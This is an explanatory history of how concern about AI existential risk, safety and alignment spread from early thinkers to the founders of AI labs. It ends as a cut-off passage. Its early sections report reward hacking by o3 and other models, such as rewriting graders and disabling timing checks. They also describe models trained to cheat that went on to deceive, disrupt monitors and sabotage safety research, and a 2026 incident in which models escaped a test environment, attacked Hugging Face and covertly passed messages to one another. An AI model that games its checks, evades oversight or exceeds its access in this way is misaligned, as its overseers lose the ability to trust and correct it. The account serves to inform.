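# How AI existential risk, AI safety and AI alignment became shared concerns in the AI industry

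## What do "AI existential risk", "AI safety" and "AI alignment" mean, and how do they overlap?

AI existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. In the 1990s and 2000s, a few people on mailing lists and blogs argued that this risk was real and that somebody should work on it. As of 2026, many of the people who build the most capable AI systems say the same, including founders and staff of the frontier labs. Frontier labs are the companies that train those systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

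AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, though many people use the name more narrowly for work on existential risk. AI alignment is the technical problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend or, in some authors' usage, goals that are good. Although existential risk is a possible outcome rather than a field or a problem, people often use the three terms interchangeably. In *AI alignment*, the software designer Andy Matuschak complains that writers treat "alignment" as a synonym for "AI safety", or as the name of the solution to AI risk.

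The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes some futures in which people survive, such as life under a global totalitarian state that could never fall. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be horrible but not existential, because humanity could eventually recover. Asteroids and engineered diseases can also pose existential risks, and "AI existential risk" refers to those that AI would cause.

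The definition of alignment that researchers return to most often comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). An AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano compares such an AI to a human assistant who works as hard as possible for an employer. The assistant may buy apples when the employer prefers oranges, but is still aligned because they were trying to get what the employer wanted. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called this narrower idea "intent alignment". Other definitions also require the AI to succeed. In a 2026 statement quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI describes alignment as making AI systems "behave as intended and responsive to human oversight", which concerns the system's behaviour rather than its motives. Christiano concedes that the 2018 definition is extremely imprecise,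 since it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and even less clear what "what H wants" means for a person.

### One example under all three terms

Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write software. The model writes a program, an automatic grader runs it against a set of tests, and training makes whatever led to a pass more likely next time. The company wants programs that work, but the grader measures only whether they pass the tests. If the model can edit the test files, it can get full marks by writing a good program or by altering the tests, and training reinforces both. When a model scores well in a way its developers did not intend, researchers call it reward hacking. NIST, the US government's standards agency, reports that developers have run into more of it as they have turned to reinforcement learning for complex software tasks.

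The cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, a group that tests new AI models, mostly involve OpenAI's model o3. On a programming-contest problem, o3 replaced the grading function with one that always returned a perfect score. On a task that asked for a very fast program, it searched the grader's running code for the correct answer, returned that answer, and disabled the step that let the grader measure the time. METR detected reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one collection of tasks, and in every run of one task in another collection, where o3 could read the whole scoring function. Newer models still do this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a METR finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks.

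On Christiano's definition, whether this is an alignment failure depends on what the model was trying to do. If it was trying to write a correct program and the tests missed a bug, the failure is one of skill and of testing. An early game-playing AI that drove a boat in circles to collect points, when its designers wanted it to finish the race, is a less clear case. METR attributes that behavior to limited ability, because the system lacked the general knowledge to work out what anyone intended. Modern language models do have that knowledge. After o3 produced the plan for faking the fast program, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Instructions hardly helped. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat", and 95% when METR asked for methods the designer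 had likely intended. With only 20 runs for each wording, the rise to 95% may be noise, but there is no sign of a large drop.

That looks like misalignment by any definition. Misalignment is less clear on other tasks, where o3 reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted. METR also acknowledges that a model may treat some tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. If the operator wanted a full score by any means, a model that rewrites the tests is aligned with that operator.

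Tampering is only a nuisance in a student's homework, but it becomes a safety problem when somebody could get hurt. In software that calculates drug doses, for example, checks that always report success could injure patients. METR judged the behaviour it had seen "relatively benign", because o3 described its tricks openly and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. It was more worried that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor cannot detect.

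There is also evidence that learning to cheat leads models to misbehave in other ways. In an Anthropic experiment that The Decoder describes in *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* (2025), researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. It learned to cheat, as expected. According to Rogero, it also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Further training with human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

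None of this comes near human extinction. Test-tampering bears on existential risk only if at least three more things are true. The system must be capable enough to do damage on a very large scale. It must be able to act in the world without a person approving each step. And people must be unable to correct it afterwards, because they do not notice or can no longer stop it.

An incident in July 2026 met some of these conditions. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models had by then been exploiting one of the company's internal systems for more than two months, at first to pass messages to one another. When the system crashed, OpenAI discovered what the models were doing, revoked their access, patched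 the holes and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to use the same system. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers regard the attack as the first real-world case of loss of control, and that its immediate consequences were limited. The models were capable and had a good deal of autonomy, but people could still contain them and repair the damage.

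Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' guardrails for the test, and that the models were pursuing the task OpenAI had set, not a goal of their own choosing. The reduced guardrails are a good reason not to assume that a publicly released model would do the same. The point about goals is less reassuring, because a model that attacks an outside company to get a better score is not doing what its operator wants, wherever the goal came from. Anselm Küsters, in *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face*, argues instead that the danger lay in how much freedom people had given the model to act autonomously, not in the model itself. OpenAI's own view of the event changed over the summer. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* (2026), the company first understood the event primarily as a security issue, and only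 later as a case of models turning to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

### Where the terms come apart

Solving alignment in Christiano's sense would not make AI safe. As Matuschak writes, "Aligned AI still poses terrible risk." An AI that tries to do what its operator wants would also try to help an operator who wants to build a biological weapon or hold on to power for life. Christiano treats the question of which wishes are right as a separate problem.

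An AI can also do harm without a bad motive, or without anything that could be called a motive. A self-driving car that fails to see a pedestrian is a safety problem, but not obviously an alignment problem. Rogero describes an image-recognition system meant to detect pneumonia in chest scans. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and it did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. Rogero counts this as reward hacking too, since reward hacking can happen wherever one measure stands in for another, with or without reinforcement learning. Christiano's definition of alignment hardly applies to it, since Christiano says it is hard to talk about alignment at all in systems with very low ability. A very capable, well-meaning AI could still make a catastrophic mistake, such as accidentally building an unaligned AI, which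 is one of the errors Christiano lists.

Conversely, a misaligned AI may do no harm if people keep it contained, for instance on a computer with no outside connection. Christiano classes such measures as "control", meaning ways of coping with an AI whose preferences differ from its operator's, and reserves "alignment" for avoiding that difference.

### The core argument

Why would anyone think that a fault of the test-tampering kind could end in extinction? The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, outline the usual argument and quote several people who hold it. Put in plain steps, it goes like this:

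1. AI companies may well build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, and after that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task.
2. As systems become more capable they will also become more like agents. They will carry out long sequences of actions towards distant goals, without a person supervising.
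3. Nobody knows how to make sure that those goals are the ones people want. Developers train on stand-ins, such as passed tests, and a very capable system that pursues a stand-in can end up in serious conflict with what its makers really cared about.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A system whose goals are somewhat wrong therefore has a reason to gather money, computers and influence, which sets it against people who need or control the same things. Bostrom and others call this tendency instrumental convergence.
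5. Humans control their own future because they are more capable than anything else on Earth. If AI systems overtake them at the very tasks by which they keep that control, and do not want to obey, humanity could lose it for good, or die out.

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, writes of humanity becoming "only Earth's second most powerful 'species'". The argument doesn't depend on the AI hating anyone or being conscious. People who accept it conclude that alignment research must be done before such systems exist, because the fifth step leaves no chance to try again. They disagree widely about how likely the whole chain is. In the field, a person's "p(doom)" is the probability they give to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some people who worry about AI catastrophe are more concerned about misuse, for example by terrorists or states, which could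 happen without misaligned AI.

### What "safety" covers

An outsider would probably take "AI safety" to mean any work that reduces harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this the Safety Conception and think it is the best definition available. They argue that many people in the field would agree with it if asked, but in practice use the term more narrowly, for work on catastrophic harm from future systems.

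Their evidence consists of quotations. The AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss technical work, says it exists because misaligned powerful AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. A 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues defines "The AI Safety Problem" as the threat that advanced AI could pose to human survival or lasting human control. An outside study of the field that year found its practitioners generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". Under the Safety Conception, research on biased algorithms, invasion of privacy or misinformation is equally AI safety research, but the field often treats it as marginal or as part of AI ethics, which studies AI's current harms to people and groups.

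Quotations can show that the narrow usage is common but not how common, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves cite prominent definitions that fit the broad one. One of their quotations is also open to dispute, because Ngo wrote about "AGI safety", which could be the name of a specialty within a wider field. They have to argue that Ngo meant the whole field. Still, both meanings are common in this literature. The AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed separate terms for them, which the blogger Rosie (2021) summarises. "AI safety" would mean getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, and "AI existential safety" would mean preventing risks on the scale of human extinction.

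Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose this division. They argue that a language model's hate speech and its bomb-making instructions both come from the text it learned from, so the people who study the two should share conferences and funders, and labs should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. One objection is that extinction would then get less attention. They reply that work on catastrophe would have to compete on its merits instead of automatically coming first, and they suspect it would not win. That reply will do little to reassure someone who accepts the core argument. Many AI ethics researchers object to the talk of extinction itself, not only to how the field defines its scope.

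### Rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists

The rationalists, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) come up often in the history of the concern. The rationalists are a community that formed around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong to study and improve human reasoning. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and co-founded MIRI, which published Rogero's report.

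Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Its members have donated to causes as different as malaria nets and AI safety, and they disagree about which deserves more.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists usually argue that this is because far more people could live in the future than are alive today. For a longtermist, extinction is terrible both for the people it kills and for all those who would never be born.

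The three groups overlap heavily, and one person can belong to all of them. Many people who hold the concern belong to none. For example, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on "The AI Safety Problem", were established AI researchers well before LessWrong existed. The core argument also doesn't depend on caring about distant generations, because anyone who expects superintelligence within a few decades can fear for people who are already alive.

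## Who worried about AI as a threat to human survival before AI companies did?

The worry is about as old as the electronic computer. On 15 May 1951, BBC radio broadcast *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk by the mathematician Alan Turing. He spent most of it defending the view that a suitable program could make a computer behave like a brain. Near the end, while discussing what he called the irrational objections, he conceded that a thinking machine might think better than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the upper hand by switching off the power at the right moments, they would feel humbled as a species. Pigs or rats might also overtake humanity, he said, but not for millions of years, whereas machines would almost certainly do it within a thousand years if they did it at all. He called this danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and didn't suggest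 that anyone do anything about it. *Mocking AI Panic* argues that Turing was half joking, at a time when newspapers had been running lurid stories about "electronic brains" for years.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener came closer to the modern argument. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal Science, Wiener (1960) warned that learning machines might develop strategies that baffle their programmers. One of his examples is a machine that plays war games. If the rules for winning differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including the country's own survival. He also used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the boy nearly drowns. A coding model that rewrites its tests has the same fault on a smaller scale. In 2016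 Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote that Wiener had stated the problem clearly and that nobody had solved it since.

The statistician I. J. Good added the idea of runaway self-improvement. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, reasoned that once people built a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. The result could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, so he thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. His better-known 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, calls such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But the paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent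 machine", so Good seems to have worried at least as much about building the machine too late as about losing control of it. People who quote him almost always leave that opening sentence out, as Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We...* points out.

Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event the Singularity and considered human extinction one possible outcome. In April 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired. He called for checks on the development of several dangerous technologies, including robots more intelligent than people. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*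 reported that Joy repeated the call later that year, using nuclear weapons as a comparison.

None of these five gathered people to work on the problem. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes the ideas of this period as pure speculation, without the formal framework or observations that such large claims need. Even Martin Rees, an astronomer who wrote a book about threats to civilisation, put Vinge at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or beyond it, and compared belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture. That reputation must have put off academics. But the people who organised from 2000 onwards had hardly more evidence than Good had in 1965, so lack of evidence can't fully explain why these five didn't.

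Another reason is probably that the warnings didn't give anyone specific work to do. Turing and Good were mainly writing about how to make a machine think. Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent the Singularity. Joy wanted people to hold back, which is a task more for campaigners and governments than for researchers. Good's 1959 sentence about giving machines the right aim comes closest to a research problem, but he left no method for working on it. People who found the warnings convincing also had no obvious place to meet.

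### The Extropians and the Foresight Institute

By the late 1990s, the Extropians mailing list was a meeting place for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence. Many of them also followed the Foresight Institute, an organisation chaired by K. Eric Drexler that promoted molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building things atom by atom with tiny machines. They expected enormously powerful technology within their lifetimes and mostly looked forward to it, but they were also used to discussing how it might kill everyone. Drexler's readers, for example, knew about "gray goo", a hypothetical accident in which self-copying machines escape and consume the biosphere.

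On 12 May 2001 Bostrom, then in Yale's philosophy department, told the Extropians list that he had "a presentable version" of a paper on existential risks. He had first presented it at a Foresight gathering, and it was due to be presented again at a transhumanist conference in Berlin. In a notice on Foresight's website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he asked for comments and wondered whether it could become a Foresight white paper. The Journal of Evolution and Technology published it in 2002. Transhumanists had started that journal too, so publication there did not take the paper far outside the movement. Still, scholars unwilling to cite a mailing list could now cite a published paper that defined existential risks, classified them and gave a long list of references.

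The paper sorts existential risks into four classes. Bostrom calls a civilisation "posthuman" if its members have used technology to go far beyond present human abilities.

| Class | What happens | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or an attack | Badly programmed superintelligence, fourth on the list |
| Crunches | People survive but can never reach a posthuman stage | Not listed |
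| Shrieks | A posthuman world arises, but contains only a sliver of what would be desirable | An uploaded human mind takes over (first); flawed superintelligence (second); a small group picks the first superintelligence's goals (part of the third) |
| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things people value | Not listed by name |

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, and offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war and then the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down. Badly programmed superintelligence ranked just above engineered diseases and well above asteroids. In his example, a machine is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person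 who asked. Its programmers would have mistakenly made a subgoal, such as getting more computing power, its final goal.

He also thought it would be "misguided" to put the probability of some existential disaster below 25%, and that the right figure might be considerably higher. This was a subjective estimate for all the risks together. He gave no separate estimate for AI, which in 2001 he saw as one danger among many.

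### How the Singularity Institute changed its aim

Eliezer Yudkowsky also thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. He argued that the best hope of preventing this was superintelligence, an AI cleverer than any human, so people should build it as fast as possible, before nanotechnology arrived. He announced *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) on the Extropians list on New Year's Day, when he was 20. He set 2010 as the target for superintelligence and thought 2005 would be better.

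The plan was to build "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time, until it passed human level. Volunteers would write much of the code, and an industry would grow up around it. A nonprofit would coordinate the work, funded at first by grants and later, Yudkowsky hoped, by Silicon Valley millionaires. If governments tried to regulate AI, the project should oppose the rules or evade them, if necessary by moving to Australia or China.

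In July 2000, Yudkowsky founded a nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur Yudkowsky knew from the Extropians list, provided the first funding. That September, a list member asked whether the institute meant to study the coming Singularity or to practise a belief system. Yudkowsky answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence."

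In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls that he once assumed a superintelligence was bound to work out what was right, because it would be better at moral questions than any human. He therefore thought the question of what the machine would want would resolve itself. He had avoided thinking about where the machine would get its procedure for finding out what is right. If the programmers don't write that procedure, they must write another that discovers it, and however many such steps they add, at some point they have to supply something themselves.

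Yudkowsky recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that his first doubt was a small one. In 2000 he believed he had proved that superintelligence was the right thing to build if anything was right at all, and that if life had no meaning, building it couldn't be wrong either. Then it occurred to him that people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Atkins, who was paying for the institute, probably would, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money for a project that might do something Atkins would hate. So he started to work out a fallback morality that programmers could write into the AI in case it found none by itself. In hindsight, he thinks his reasons mattered much less than the fact that he was trying, for the first time, to specify a morality in enough detail for a computer.

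In June 2001, the institute published the result, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which is nearly the length of a book. It defines Friendly AI, a name the field later dropped, as AI that, once it can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, benefits humans and does not harm them. The design must keep working however intelligent the system becomes, so Yudkowsky rules out any safeguard that depends on the AI being limited or believing something false, and he assumes that people could not restrain it by force. He also rejects the film version of the danger, arguing that selfishness and the urge to retaliate are products of human evolution, so an AI need not have them unless somebody puts them in.

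The hard part is that programmers make mistakes about what is good, so Yudkowsky proposed that the AI treat its goals as something it could learn more about. Burden explains that the AI would aim to become more Friendly and refine its idea of Friendliness from experience. Ideally, it would do the right thing even where all its programmers were wrong about what that was. On policy, the table of contents marks regulation and giving up the technology with a minus sign, and "selective support" with a plus sign.

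In the book, Yudkowsky also answers an objection much like Bostrom's example, in which an AI takes over the solar system to solve a mathematical problem. He points out that everyone who hears that story knows at once that the AI has behaved badly, so an AI that fully understood how people make such judgments might avoid the mistake without any crude restrictions. This is a reasonable hope, but a system can understand what people would object to without having any reason to avoid it. The idea that changed Yudkowsky's mind the following year concerns this gap between understanding and motivation.

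In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky describes comparing human intelligence with natural selection, two very different processes that both produce intricate designs. For a science fiction story he invented a third, a mindless physical effect that forces a chosen outcome to happen. All three pushed the future into a narrow range of possibilities, and he called anything that does this an optimization process. He no longer assumed that a goal had to be something a thinking being wanted and might reconsider. He now saw an AI as a kind of engine with two parts, a model that predicts which actions lead to which outcomes, and a "utility function" that scores the outcomes. Improving the model does nothing to correct the utility function, so a system that is excellent at predicting and planning but has the wrong utility function will steer very competently towards something worthless. Bostrom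 later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

Yudkowsky then looked again at the AI he had designed in 1997. He concluded that, as far as the design made sense at all, the AI would have killed everyone and turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools that served no purpose, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy that nothing would use.

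Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, says he concluded at once that he had to stop. He had always argued that if his project slowed down, someone less careful would win the race. Now he thought that being the most careful was worth nothing if even the most careful project didn't know how to set the goal. He had not realised that "Nature was allowed to kill me", and although he had understood that nanotechnology could kill everyone, he had never really believed that the Singularity could.

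The argument shows that a superintelligence could pursue a worthless goal, but not that disaster is the default. That conclusion also requires two later steps of the core argument: that a superintelligence would tend to gather resources, as Steve Omohundro described in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and that humans would lose control before anyone could correct it. Burden questions whether a superintelligence would maximise a utility function at all, since human beings are generally intelligent and don't obviously do so.

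All of these recollections date from 2008, and Yudkowsky admits that he isn't sure what order the events happened in, "let alone what year". He puts the break in late 2002, while *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, a LessWrong page he edited with a colleague, puts it in 2003. He also tells the story as a lesson for AI researchers who won't slow down, which may make the break seem more clear-cut than it was. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's tax filings gave its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" until 2006. So the institute still meant to build the AI, and the main change was that it would first work out what goals the AI should have.

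Yudkowsky next tried to answer that question in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposes that the AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, wherever people's wishes would then agree. He did not settle how much agreement would be enough.

### From a mailing list to an audience

Not everyone who was interested in the Singularity worried about it. Yudkowsky's mailing list, SL4, was for people who were no longer shocked by the wilder ideas about the future. In a 2002 exchange there with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, he complained about Ray Kurzweil, the most famous proponent of the Singularity. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil thought he had won the argument once an audience believed the Singularity would happen, and met any talk of influencing it with "blank incomprehension".

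In 2002 Yudkowsky began to test whether people could keep a dangerous AI locked up. He played an AI in a box and tried to persuade another person, the gatekeeper, to let it out. The gatekeepers released the AI in both games that year and in a third in 2005. The trials were few and the volunteers came from his own circle, but the games made an abstract assumption in *Creating Friendly AI* easy to grasp.

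Bostrom meanwhile took the subject into a university. In 2003 he published a thought experiment about a paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It converts the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips or the means to make them, and it resists anyone who interferes, since interference would mean fewer paperclips. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied threats from advanced AI and other large questions about humanity's prospects. Being based at Oxford made it easier for academics to take part. The 2008 book Global Catastrophic Risks included a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky, who had no university post.

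The largest new readership came from the rationalists, whose subject was human reasoning rather than AI. The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. Yudkowsky wrote for it often, and his own mistakes about AI were some of his main examples of bad thinking. He thought an AI could improve itself very fast, in one place. Hanson never accepted that scenario, and the two debated it at length on the blog in late 2008. Hanson compared it to a company that keeps its best tools to itself, uses them to build better ones, and plans to burst out and take over the world economy. He asked readers what it would take to convince them to invest in such a company.

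In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts to start LessWrong, a site where anyone could write. In its account of that year, quoted in the *Timeline of AI safety*, the Singularity Institute (SIAI) called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment". Many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there. People came to the site for essays on probability and self-deception, and found AI risk presented as a conclusion that clear thinking leads to. Critics of the field have since emphasized these origins.

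The institute also held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. According to the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), it drew about 1,000 people and coverage from Time, NPR and The New York Times. Founders of DeepMind were among those who attended. The attendance is weak evidence of how many people shared the institute's fears, since the Summit was just as much for Kurzweil's admirers.

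The Silicon Valley money that Yudkowsky had hoped for in 2000 also arrived. The *Timeline of AI safety* names Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as key funders of these early organisations. Funding from effective altruist foundations came later.

### How AI researchers responded

They mostly ignored it, and those who did respond tended to ask for a working program. McCullagh's *Making HAL Your Pal* (2001) profiled Yudkowsky in Wired that April, and when the article reached the Extropians list, some members took the critics' side. Eugene Leitl sided with those saying "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Adrian Tymes (2001) agreed, although he had once offered to help implement part of Yudkowsky's plan. If even the people most open to the idea wanted a demonstration, university researchers were likely to want one too.

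Yudkowsky's change of mind made this worse, because he now thought writing code was the wrong thing to do. He wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that anyone in the field who says "I'm not ready to write code" loses status at once. Goertzel, who had praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in years, commented that plenty of academics did theoretical AI research like this. A reader called Caledonian had a more damaging complaint. He didn't expect code, but after all these years he wanted a formal definition of "Friendly", or anything quantitative. The complaint was fair, because *Creating Friendly AI* defines the word by its effects on people and leaves the rest to judgment.

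A few academics did engage with these concerns. The philosopher Colin Allen, who co-wrote a 2008 book on how to build machines that make moral decisions, published a reply to Yudkowsky's essay *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the dangers of artificial general intelligence in a 2004 book, apparently without getting the idea from Bostrom or Yudkowsky. In December 2009, the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky, which no earlier edition had done. The citation wasn't necessarily an endorsement, but students could now come across the idea in an ordinary AI course.

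Shane Legg, an AI researcher who took the danger seriously, commented on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay that the plan to solve Friendliness before building the AI was risky in practice. He thought Yudkowsky would probably miss important things without a concrete design to study. He also argued that Friendliness would take longer to solve than the first powerful AI would take to build, so a small group that insisted on solving it first would lose the race and have little effect on the future. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, answered that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know it is a good place to be. Yudkowsky replied that the two problems were one, because doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI." Legg was not persuaded. He won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch, and in 2010 he co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

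## How did the concern reach the founders of the AI companies?

Shane Legg was worried about advanced AI well before he co-founded an AI company. As a software engineer he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that there was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, an estimate he told TIME he had never changed. He took it seriously enough to start a doctorate in AI in 2003. His thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is mostly mathematics about idealised agents that learn to do well in environments they know nothing about beforehand. At the end, he wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, and urged people to prepare for it.

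In 2011 a member of LessWrong emailed questions to AI experts, and Legg, by then a co-founder of DeepMind, replied. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease a close second. Asked how likely human extinction would be if somebody built AI badly, he put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

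Legg's answers partly explain why he would start a company to build AGI despite those numbers. He didn't see how anyone could make a thing safe without understanding what it was or how it would work, so he expected abstract safety work to stay shaky until AGI research had got further. He had also disagreed with Yudkowsky about this in 2008. He thought too few people knew about the risk, but he was nervous about spreading the word. He wrote that there might be an arms race if large companies or governments "start to secretly panic".

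### DeepMind and its ethics board

Legg met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer, in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London. The next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. They needed an investor who didn't find AGI absurd, and Hassabis thought of Peter Thiel, who funded the Singularity Institute's annual Summit. Hodson's magazine article *DeepMind and Google*, based on 25 mostly anonymous sources, reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the 2010 Summit. He gave a talk there on neuroscience and AGI, but he mainly wanted a minute with Thiel.

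Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so he started the conversation by talking about the bishop and the knight, which are worth the same although their strengths are different. According to Business Insider, which cites The New York Times, Thiel agreed to meet all three DeepMind founders the following day and later invested about $2.25 million. Hodson gives the sum as £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. Most of DeepMind's first funding therefore came from a contact its founders made at the Singularity Institute's conference.

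Thiel doesn't seem to have shared the institute's fears. At the 2009 Summit he said he was more afraid of the Singularity taking too long than of a robot uprising. Jaan Tallinn is a better example of the concern itself reaching an investor. In the edited transcript of a phone call (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn credits the Singularity Institute with bringing the problem to his attention and remarks that the AI developers he talked to weren't necessarily aware of it. His fund invested in DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

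In job interviews, Legg told applicants how soon AGI might arrive and what could go wrong, and watched their reaction, because "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers." Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that talking to him had made her worry about her children's future.

Elon Musk heard about the danger at least partly from Hassabis. In Maureen Dowd's 2017 account in Vanity Fair, the two men met at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and compared the importance of their projects. Musk said that a colony on Mars would give people somewhere to go if AI turned on humanity. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there. Musk invested in DeepMind, and in June 2014 he told CNBC that he had done so to keep an eye on the technology, not to make money.

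Google bought DeepMind for about $600 million in January 2014. A LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis says that Musk had boasted about his stake in DeepMind to Google's co-founder Larry Page, which may have helped prompt Google's interest. Musk tried to buy the company himself, but Hassabis turned him down, mainly because Google could credibly promise enough computing power.

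DeepMind's founders asked for safeguards as part of the sale to Google. Hodson describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies signed in the year before the sale. It gave control of any AGI technology DeepMind might build to a panel called the Ethics Board, so that Google could not simply take it. A source close to both companies told Hodson that all three founders sat on the panel. This was a remarkable concession for a buyer, though Google may have thought it was giving up little, since the clause would matter only if AGI arrived.

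Nobody outside the company could judge whether the ethics board did anything. 9to5Google covered the news in 2014 in *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*. In *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), as quoted on a blog, Hassabis said that the members' names would probably come out "shortly". He described the members as philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, and said his engineers didn't need ethics advice yet because DeepMind was nowhere near anything worrying. The list was still secret when Hodson wrote about three years later.

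### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Until 2014, anyone who wanted the full argument had to put it together from blog posts, a few papers and *Creating Friendly AI*. That July, Oxford University Press published Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which set it out in one volume.

Bostrom begins with the ways in which a mind far beyond human ability might arise, such as ordinary AI, detailed simulations of human brains, and biological enhancement. He then asks how fast the last stretch would go, and gives a simple formula:

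rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

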